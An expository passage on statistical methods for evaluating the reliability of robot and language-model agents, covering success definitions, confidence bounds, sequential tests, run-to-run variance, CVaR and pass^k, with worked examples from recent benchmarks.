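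A momentary success may require very little, as a case in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) shows. The robot had to store a block in a drawer and leave the drawer open. The evaluation code included a condition that the goal must hold for 300 steps, but another part of the program stopped the robot at the first step that met the goal. In one run, the program recorded a success while the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second, or 8 centimetres per control step, and nobody checked whether the block stayed in the drawer.

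The right success rule depends on whether the goal is an event or a lasting state. One of Schroeder and colleagues' tasks is to touch a strawberry, and the robot has finished once it has touched it. Holding a can needs to last, because the usual reason for picking something up is to do something with it next. But a rule that checks only the final step would pass a robot that drops the can at step 90 and picks it up again at step 195. A stricter rule would require the robot to hold the can for a stated number of steps and to be holding it at the end.

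The time limit also affects the two rules differently. If success at any moment counts, giving the same policy more time cannot lower its success rate, because later mistakes don't undo an earlier success. If only success at the end counts, more time may lower the rate by giving the robot longer to drop things.

Reporting both success at any moment and success at the end of the episode takes almost no extra work. Every episode that ends in success also had a moment of success, so the difference between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal and then lost it. If a robot lifts the can in 18 of 20 episodes and still holds it at the end of 15, it lost the can in three. Shukla and colleagues get more detail by having the simulator log each contact, grasp and drop. Their headline figure is success at any moment, but the log lets them separate clean successes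 from those that involved a drop.

Schroeder and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot reaches the goal at any moment. That is reasonable for testing whether their rewards could teach a robot to reach a goal at all, but it would mislead someone choosing a robot for a kitchen. They report success on 24 of 40 tasks, where success on a task means a success rate of at least 50 percent. A robot would meet that standard if it never lifted the can in half of its episodes and lifted it but then dropped it in the other half.

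### The conditions belong to the result

The same frozen policy can have a different success rate for each combination of starting states, environment, action setting, time limit and definition of success. According to Stable-Baselines3, code that rescales rewards or ends episodes early will also change the test results, unless the tester records the original values first.

Shukla and colleagues found an extreme example when they tested policies for closing a fridge. The policies succeeded in 87 percent of episodes in the apartments used for training, but in none in an apartment layout withheld from training, because the fridge door opened into a wall and the arm could not reach the handle. Each figure is the success rate only for the layouts tested, not for the agent in general.

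Someone who plans to use an agent under different conditions can sometimes adjust a published result. If a policy succeeds in 95 percent of episodes in normal light and 40 percent in dim light, then in a home that is dim a fifth of the time it should succeed in about 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent. This calculation requires a separate success rate for each condition, and it works only for tested conditions. Reweighting the results from the familiar apartments would not have predicted the failure with the fridge.

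## What a run of successes proves about the failure rate

Suppose an agent balances the pole for all 200 steps in each of 100 test episodes. The tester has frozen the policy, drawn a new starting state for every episode and fixed the definition of success. The observed failure rate is zero, but an agent that drops the pole once in a thousand episodes would also complete 100 episodes without a failure nine times out of ten.

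We can work out what a clean record proves by assuming that every episode in the test has the same unknown probability p of failing, and that the outcome of one episode doesn't affect the next. The starts can still vary in difficulty. If the tester draws them at random from a mixture of easy and hopeless ones, every episode has the same chance of failing before its start is known.

### The zero-failure bound

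An agent that fails with probability p succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ (for k attempts at a single task, researchers call this probability pass^k). The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so at 95 percent confidence

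p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that an agent failing once in 1,000 episodes does this well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

*RealDexUMI* and *WISE* used 20 trials to test their real robots. Even if every trial succeeds, the failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The simulated cart can complete these trials quickly, but a physical robot that needs five minutes per trial would take about 250 hours to complete 2,995. For much rarer failures, testers need other methods,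 such as importance sampling, which tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in practice and then adjusts the estimated failure rate to compensate.

The demonstration takes many more trials if the tester allows for one failure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester then has to plan about 4,740 trials from the outset.

The 95 percent describes the method, in that a tester who always uses this bound will set it below the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of tests. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95 percent chance of failing less than 3 percent of the time, because that probability also depends on which failure rates were plausible before the test. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, start by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, after 100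 successes in a row, the next episode has a 1 in 102 chance of failing, or about 1 percent.

The estimated failure rate also depends on what the tester assumes before the test. If ten similar agents all turned out to have a fault that shows up once in 500 episodes, the eleventh probably has it too. Running 100 episodes without a failure should hardly change the tester's mind, since an agent with that fault would do the same 82 percent of the time.

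### Confidence intervals

When some trials fail, the tester needs an interval for the success rate. The simplest is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it doesn't work for reliable agents. After ten successes in ten trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, gives the same interval because every sample contains only successes.

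The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate success rate s instead of from the observed rate p̂. It includes every s for which

|p̂ − s| ≤ 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If an agent succeeds in all ten of its trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate s is 0.72 to 1.00, so its failure rate could be as high as 0.28. The interval contains every s that satisfies 1 − s ≤ 1.96√(s(1 − s)/10). For s below 1, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives 1 − s ≤ 0.384s, so s is at least 0.72.

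The exact binomial interval uses the coin-toss probabilities without approximation. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5 percent probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would. For ten out of ten, the lower end solves s¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.69. The zero-failure bound gives 0.74 for the same data because it puts the whole 5 percent on one side.

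With more trials, the two intervals nearly agree. For the agent with three early falls in 100 episodes, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 91.5 to 99.0 percent, and the exact interval is 91.5 to 99.4 percent.

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95 percent of the time on average across different success rates, but can do so less often at particular rates. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 0.17 percent. One failure in 100 trials gives a Wilson interval that begins at 0.18 percent, just above the true rate, so the interval misses whenever the test contains a failure, which happens in about 16 percent of tests. With one failure, the exact interval begins at 0.03 percent and includes the true rate.

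The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a table of ordinary success rates. The exact method is better if someone will rely on the stated limit. Its one-sided version is the right choice for a tester who cares only about how high the failure rate could be.

### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents takes many trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for success rates between 25 and 75 percent. If the number of trials, n, is at least 36, the 95 percent interval is roughly the observed rate plus or minus 1/√n. With 100 trials per agent, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way, so if one agent succeeds in 60 trials and another in 70, each result lies within the other's interval.

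If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with mean p̄, a standard formula for the number of trials each agent needs is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good agents to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 60 and 70 percent, n is 356 trials per agent, or 712 altogether. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Distinguishing an agent that fails 1 percent of the time from one that fails 2 percent takes about 2,300 trials per agent.

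Tests on real robots rarely come near these numbers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies flip a pancake and serve it. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and the other in 11 of 17 (65 percent). The team calculated an 11 percent chance that the policy with the lower score is actually the better one. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would leave almost no doubt, so they ask researchers to publish the number of trials along with the percentage. Small tests of language-model agents have the same problem. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

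### Looking more than once

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the number of trials in advance, ran them once and reported the result. A tester who checks the results repeatedly and reports the most favorable one can make almost any agent appear reliable.

The crudest way to make an unreliable agent look reliable is to retest it until it passes. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of passing each independent test, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so it has about an 89 percent chance of passing at least once.

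A moving window, such as the 100 consecutive episodes on Gym's leaderboard, has the same effect less visibly, because nobody fixes in advance which 100 episodes count. Agent B, which falls early in one episode out of twenty, passes about 12 percent of 100-episode blocks. Over 1,000 episodes, the chance that at least one of the ten separate blocks passes is 72 percent. The real chance is higher still, because the moving window also covers 891 other stretches that overlap these blocks.

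A tester who restarts the count after every failure can also end up reporting too low a failure rate. An agent that fails once in 500 episodes has only a 0.25 percent chance of completing 2,995 episodes in a row without a failure. But if the tester keeps restarting the count, the agent will complete such a run after about 200,000 episodes on average, and the tester will then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

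Choosing the best checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, also inflates results. If a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 80 percent, and tests each on 50 episodes, the best will score about 90 percent on average. The extra 10 points are luck, and they disappear when the developer tests that checkpoint again on fresh episodes. Choosing a checkpoint this way is fine, but reporting the score used to choose it overstates the agent's reliability.

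Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that this sort of selection had reversed a published ranking on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives algorithms only two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's results used a maximum over evaluation scores, while most other papers used the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result, and their own experiments strongly favoured DER.

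A tester running several tests can pool all the results or make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so ten tests at 0.5 percent each have at most a 5 percent chance of producing any false alarm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends corrections of this kind for papers that compare many algorithms on many tasks.

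### Tests that may stop early

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when one robot is plainly better than another after ten. But the tester can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop as soon as it shows a difference. When Snyder and colleagues simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard way of comparing two success rates, the false-alarm rate exceeded the stated 5 percent. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting in advance for every check of the results.

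STEP, Snyder and colleagues' own sequential test, requires the evaluator to choose two values before testing begins: the permitted probability of a false alarm, say 5 percent, and the maximum number of trials per policy, say 100. After each pair of trials, a program takes the number of trials each policy has had and each policy's number of successes, and looks up the decision for that combination in a table. The decision is to declare the first policy better, declare the second better, or continue testing.

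The program builds this table before the test starts. It spreads the 5 percent evenly over the 100 possible stopping points, so the cumulative false-alarm probability can be at most 0.05 percent after the first trial, 0.1 percent after the second and so on. At each point, it marks as many combinations for stopping as that limit allows. It checks the limit by calculating how often two equally good policies would reach the marked combinations, across a range of shared success rates. If the evidence is still weak after 100 trials, the test ends without a decision.

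STEP saves more trials when the two policies' success rates are further apart. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and a longer-trained version in 92 percent. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Over three simulated tasks, it needed a total of 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential tests and 1,500 for the full batches. The headline figure of up to 32 percent fewer trials comes from the comparison with the earlier tests. The individual tasks ranged from 36 trials per policy, for success rates of 8 and 39 percent, to 225, for rates of 0 and 3 percent.

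When two policies have similar success rates, no test can reliably tell them apart from a small number of trials. Snyder and colleagues ran a robot policy 100 times in a kitchen with few distracting objects and 100 times with more. It put a carrot on a plate in 68 percent of the first set of trials and 59 percent of the second. Neither STEP nor the other two sequential tests reached a decision. If those percentages were the true rates, a test would have to allow for about 500 trials to confirm the difference.

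STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a successor, N-SCORE, that accepts any bounded score, including partial credit for finishing part of a task. It resembles a gambler betting that the new policy is better. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and after each pair of trials the program multiplies the stake by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

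where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction at risk. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. So the tester can check after every trial and stop at 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight trials in which only the new policy succeeds, and none in which only the old one does, bring the stake to 25.6. The real program adjusts ξ as results come in.

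On five simulated household tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 trials using partial credit, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. Full batches took 2,000 trials, so N-SCORE's total was 70 percent lower, the reduction the paper reports. On real robots, N-SCORE needed 286 trials, STEP 376 and full batches 500, while an older general-purpose test needed slightly fewer than N-SCORE, at 260. STEP is still the fastest of the tests compared on success-or-failure data.

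N-SCORE is fast partly because it compares average scores that include partial credit, which is easier than comparing how often policies finish the task. Suppose one policy always completes 90% of a task but never finishes it, while another finishes in 80% of trials and does nothing in the rest. Their average scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so with enough trials N-SCORE would rank the first policy higher, although it has never succeeded. Partial credit is useful to a developer deciding which design to pursue, but for a claim about the failure rate it has the same problem as reward thresholds, because good partial results make up for failures.

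### One agent or the algorithm that produced it

A claim about one trained agent rests on that agent's episodes, whereas a claim about an algorithm rests on the number of training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is therefore right about algorithms but wrong about individual agents when it dismisses results from a single training run as "an anecdote."

The zero-failure bound can be much tighter for a trained agent than for the algorithm that trained it. Suppose a researcher trains five agents and each succeeds in all 1,000 test episodes. Each agent's failure rate is then below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence for each. But the algorithm has produced only five agents, all of them good, so at the same confidence level the share of training runs that produce a bad agent could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent.

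This is why some researchers now use far more than five runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 training seeds for each variant of its algorithm and gives Wilson intervals for the chance that a new seed reaches a given stage of the task. If all 50 seeds reach it, the interval is 92.9 to 100 percent, so the chance that a new seed fails could still be as high as about 7 percent.

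The number of training runs needed to compare two algorithms depends on how much each algorithm's success rate varies between runs. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 16 training runs of each algorithm, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 98. Adding test episodes reduces the noise in each agent's measured score but does not reduce the variation between training runs.

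In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues noted that researchers typically did only three to ten runs, largely because training took so much computing time. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games could take a graphics processor over 1,000 days. To test how reliable results from so few runs were, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on the Atari 100k games, then drew small samples from those runs and treated each sample as a separate published experiment.

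The median score over games, the standard summary at the time, varied so much between samples of runs that some published rankings were in doubt. By one estimate, measuring it precisely enough would take 50 to 100 runs. Even when an algorithm was compared with itself, using two different sets of 100 runs, apparent differences of 20 percent were possible.

Few laboratories could carry out 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed a way to get more information from a handful. Their software library, rliable, summarises results with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. An ordinary mean can depend on one or two games with enormous scores, and a median doesn't change even if the algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean isn't distorted by a few enormous scores, and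 it needs fewer runs than the median to give a narrow confidence interval.

The interquartile mean is a poor measure of reliability. If five of 20 training runs score 0 and the other 15 score 100, the mean is 75, but the interquartile mean is 100 because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and the five failures make up the lowest quarter. It was designed to rank algorithms by typical performance, so anyone concerned about occasional severe failures has to look at the scores it discards.

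To estimate uncertainty, rliable uses a stratified bootstrap. It draws training runs with replacement, separately for each task, recalculates the summary, and repeats this many times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the recalculated values. Agarwal and colleagues checked this interval against a larger set of runs and found that it is too narrow with only three runs.

In that experiment, each run's score was already an average over 100 test episodes. If the individual episodes are available, a tester can use a two-level bootstrap, which draws training runs with replacement and then draws episodes within each selected run. Pooling all the episodes and drawing from the pool would treat 1,000 episodes from five agents as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the algorithm. The two-level bootstrap avoids this by keeping each agent's episodes together, but it can't account for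 kinds of agent missing from the sample. If one training run in ten goes wrong, five runs will include no bad one 59 percent of the time, and the interval will then not reflect the problem.

*CRAX* (2026), a fast simulator for research on safe reinforcement learning, made it practical to train each algorithm 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95 percent interval for the final score extended about 90 percent of the mean in either direction. This fell to 40 percent with three runs and 22 percent with five, then decreased slowly as more runs were added. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to produce similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30 percent of the mean in either direction after 20 runs, since training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

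Practice still varies. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses between 8 and 24 seeds, depending on the experiment. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) calculates its intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which suits a large number of runs. For five runs, the multiplier should be 2.78, as in the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With 1.96, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true mean only about 88 percent of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed.

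### When trials are not independent

Every bound and test discussed so far, including STEP and N-SCORE, assumes independent trials. But trials often share a starting position, a random seed or a worn gripper, and then n trials provide less information than n independent ones would.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72 and 80 percent of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the start largely decided the outcome. If r trials from each of m starts have outcomes with correlation ρ, they are worth about

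mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For the shirts, mr is 25. If the start settled the outcome completely, ρ would be 1 and the 25 trials would be worth five.

The towel-folding comparison in Snyder and colleagues has the same structure, with five starts repeated ten times each. It is good evidence that the longer-trained policy is better from those five starts. Evidence that it is better in general is limited to five examples, and the 95 percent guarantee doesn't apply to that claim because the theory requires a fresh random start for every trial. If 50 trials from independent starts all succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8 percent. If the 50 successes come from only five starts, and the start alone determines the outcome, the bound is 45 percent.

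Simulated tests can accidentally repeat the same trials. A tester may run ten copies of the simulator in parallel to save time and give them all the same random seed. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, every copy plays the same ten episodes. The log then contains 100 successes from only ten different trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 3 percent. Counting the distinct starting states in the log is enough to catch this mistake.

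Deliberately sharing seeds can help a comparison, as can sharing a list of starting states. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* starts the first run of every variant from the same random-number generator state, matches later runs in the same way, and averages the 50 differences between matched runs. Luck common to both variants cancels out of those differences but remains in each variant's own average.

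Conditions also change during a test as cameras shift, lighting varies and grippers wear. If a tester runs all of policy A's trials in the morning and all of policy B's in the afternoon, the effects of these changes look like a difference between the policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session, matching the starting positions with an image overlay and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. Alternating protects the comparison because the changes then affect both policies about equally, but the success rates still depend on the conditions that day.

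They had seen that this effect can be large. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, they tried the same policy from the same four arrangements and it failed all eight trials, including those from two arrangements where it had never failed before. Pooling the 28 trials would give a success rate of 46 percent, which does not describe the robot's performance in either period.

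## Measures of consistency and of the worst runs

Even a precisely measured success rate doesn't show how bad an agent's failures are or whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. A tester can measure how bad they are by averaging the results of only the worst episodes, but has to run each task several times to see whether failures recur on the same tasks.

### Spread and the worst episodes

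Chan and colleagues measure the spread of a set of returns by its interquartile range, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. They prefer this to the standard deviation because returns during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. For risk they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the average return over a chosen percentage of episodes, those with the lowest returns.

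The two cart-pole agents both average exactly 195 steps, but one falls early in three of 100 episodes and the other always falls at step 195. CVaR distinguishes them because it averages only the worst episodes, and so is lower for the first agent.

| | Three early falls in 100 episodes | Always falls at step 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 195 | 195 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 100 | 195 |

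The worst five episodes of the agent with early falls have returns of 33, 33, 34, 200 and 200, which add up to 500. The interquartile range of its returns is zero because both quartiles are 200. An agent could drop the pole in 24 percent of its episodes and still have an interquartile range of zero, so this measure is no use for finding occasional failures.

Chan and colleagues define CVaR by the formula

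CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where X is the return, α is the chosen share, and VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the return at the α-quantile. The formula works when returns vary continuously but goes wrong when many episodes have the same return. Only 3 percent of the episodes with early falls end before step 200, so the 5 percent quantile is 200. Every episode has a return of 200 or less, so the formula averages all of them and gives 195, as if the falls made no difference. A safer definition averages exactly the worst share α:

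CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(u) du

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of the return. For 100 episodes and α = 5 percent, this means sorting the returns and averaging the lowest five, which gives the 100 in the table.

CVaR depends heavily on α, the share of worst episodes it averages. For the agent with early falls, the worst 3 percent of episodes average 33 steps, the worst 5 percent average 100, and the worst 10 percent average 150. A CVaR therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester also reports α.

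CVaR does little to reveal failures much rarer than α. Suppose an agent falls after 10 steps once in 1,000 episodes and otherwise lasts all 200 steps. The worst 5 percent of its episodes average 196.2, which is better than the agent that always reaches 195. Setting α to 0.1 percent lowers the figure to 10, but in a test of 1,000 episodes that is the return of a single episode. A test of 100 episodes will usually include no falls, and CVaR will then be 200 at any α.

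CVaR also adds nothing if the tester scores each episode 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then equals 1 − p/α when the failure rate p is below α, and zero when p is higher. CVaR is useful when failures differ in severity and are common enough to appear in the test.

### Time, training runs and episodes

Chan and colleagues apply these two ideas to changes over time within a training run, differences between training runs, and differences between episodes of a fixed policy. This gives seven measures rather than six, because they track two kinds of drop over time.

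| Source of variation | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations, within a sliding window | CVaR of those changes; CVaR of the drawdown |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each run's curve | CVaR of final performance across runs |
| Episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |

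Measuring changes instead of raw scores keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. The drawdown is how far performance has fallen below its highest point so far. If successive evaluations give averages of 200, 190, 180 and 170, each drop is only 10, but the drawdown reaches 30. The drawdown therefore reveals a slow decline that appears in the short-term measure only as a series of small dips.

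A user who has already chosen an agent needs only the bottom row. The middle row matters to a developer who is about to train a new agent and wants to know how bad an unlucky run might be. The top row matters if people depend on the agent while it is still learning, or if the developer has to decide how often to save a copy of it.

Chan and colleagues say they tested algorithms on seven simulated-robot tasks but name only six: Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker2d. They also analysed four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. For each measure, they ranked the algorithms within each task and then averaged the ranks.

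The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best medians but relatively poor reliability after training. During training, SAC was better than TD3 on every reliability measure. In the Atari games, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, had significantly better median performance than IQN, a DQN variant that learns the distribution of possible returns. IQN still did better than Rainbow on many of the reliability measures, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

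These results don't show how much the differences matter, because ranks don't measure the size of the gaps between algorithms. The algorithm in last place could be dropping the pole constantly or wobbling slightly more than the others. Each fixed policy also had only 30 test episodes on the robots, so the worst 5 percent is one and a half episodes.

### Success on every attempt

When an agent's job consists of separate tasks that it either completes or doesn't, a tester can measure consistency more directly. For a task on which one attempt succeeds with probability θ, two quantities describe k independent attempts:

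pass^k = θ^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. At k = 1 both equal θ, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, unless θ is 0 or 1. To score an agent on a set of tasks, the tester calculates either measure for each task and then averages the results.

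Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of their attempts at a set of ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. The erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | more than 0.9999 |

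The steady agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so neither retries nor repetition changes its score. The erratic agent will almost certainly solve any given task at least once in eight tries, but it has only a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸) of solving it all eight times.

Averaging the success rates before raising the result to the eighth power gives 0.17 for both agents, which hides the difference pass^k should reveal. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn against this shortcut in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If an agent's average success rate is μ, its true pass^k can be anywhere from μ^k, if it is equally good at every task, to μ, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

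Pass@k suits tasks where correct results can be identified and failed attempts do no harm. For example, a programmer with good automatic tests can generate eight candidate programs and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits tasks where every attempt needs to succeed, such as answering eight customers with the same problem.

### Two answers from the same ten runs

The tester doesn't know θ and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at a task, one standard estimate of pass^8 is 0.17 and another is 0.02.

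The plug-in estimate treats the observed success rate as if it were the true one, so it gives (8/10)⁸ = 0.17. The unbiased estimate asks what share of the possible groups of eight runs contains only successes. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so it gives 1/45 = 0.02. With c successes in n runs, the formulas are

plug-in: (c/n)^k

unbiased: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

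where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is less than k.

Both are estimates of θ⁸. If θ is 0.8, the true value is 0.17. Over many tests of ten runs, the unbiased estimate averages 0.17, but it is 0 in about a third of the tests (those with fewer than eight successes), 0.02 after eight successes, 0.2 after nine and 1 after ten. The plug-in estimate varies less but averages 0.29, because θ⁸ rises faster as θ approaches 1, so lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky results lower it. The plug-in estimate is correct when a test produces exactly eight successes, but a tester who always uses it will overstate reliability on average.

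Ten runs of a single task are too few for either estimate to be very reliable. For an average over hundreds of tasks, the unbiased estimate is better because the errors in individual tasks tend to cancel. However, it cannot distinguish between weak agents, because any task with fewer than k successes scores zero.

### Language-model agents on business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave language-model agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. The benchmark, ThinkingBox, covers retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer asks for a refund on part of an order. The agent must find the order, check the company's policy, ask for anything the customer left out, and change the right record.

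A program then compares the final database with the expected one. The attempt fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything else. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for example to confirm that it reveals no confidential information. The same model plays the customer, whose opening request is identical in every attempt. The customer's later replies and the agent's choices vary, so the 20 runs test whether an agent can handle slightly different versions of the same conversation.

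| Model | Average success | Solved at least once in 20 | Published pass^20 | Solved 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 7.5% |

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), solved more tasks at least once than any other model tested. But its pass^20 was only 17.60 percent, compared with 47.53 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

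The published gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is probably too small, because the two figures seem to come from different estimators. Li and colleagues say they use the plug-in estimate, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs (241 of 507), which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. The plug-in estimate would almost certainly be higher, because it also gives partial credit for the 160 tasks the model solved in only some runs. On the unbiased estimate, Kimi-K3 scores 13.4 percent.

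GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, is a better comparison for Kimi-K3 because their average success rates differ by less than one percentage point. Astra solved 231 tasks every time and never solved 147. Its outcome varied on the other 129, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. Astra behaves much like the steady agent above and Kimi-K3 like the erratic one, but their average success rates don't show this difference.

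Dividing the unbiased pass^20 by the average success rate gives the probability that an agent that has just solved a task will also solve it the next 19 times, because it divides the chance of 20 successes by the chance of one. This probability is about 78 percent for Astra, 71 percent for Claude Opus 5, 39 percent for GPT-5.4 and 23 percent for Kimi-K3. A successful demonstration is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra will solve the task consistently, but weak evidence that Kimi-K3 will.

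Retrying would not fix the erratic agents' failures in this kind of work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81 percent, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then marked the task as finished, with no question in its closing message. In 43 percent, the database contained unwanted changes. The benchmark resets its database before each attempt, but a real company's database keeps the changes from a failed attempt, so retrying a refund may pay the customer twice.

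Pass^20 is also very sensitive to small faults in the test. Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. If such errors occurred in 1 percent of attempts, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. The simulated customer can also cause failures by inventing a fact that misleads the agent. An automatic check flagged about 6 percent of its replies as unsupported, though two human reviewers each agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. But in most tasks, what the agent tells the customer doesn't affect the result, so an agent that makes the right change and then describes it wrongly still passes.

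### Reinforcement learning and consistency

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B further by reinforcement learning, which can show how this kind of training affects consistency. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model attempts each training task several times and learns to favour the choices it made in its better attempts. The reward was 1 if the attempt passed every check and 0 otherwise. The 187 training tasks were separate from the 507 test tasks.

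Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on ThinkingBox, compared the model before and after training. Its average success rate rose from 51.70 to 60.78 percent, but pass@20 hardly changed, and the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant either. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 both rose. They conclude that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and did little to help it solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

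The choice of training tasks may partly explain this. Li and colleagues left out tasks the model appeared to solve less than 8 percent of the time, which gave it little chance to learn anything entirely new. They also left out tasks it appeared to solve at least 90 percent of the time, so it trained on few tasks where failures were already rare.

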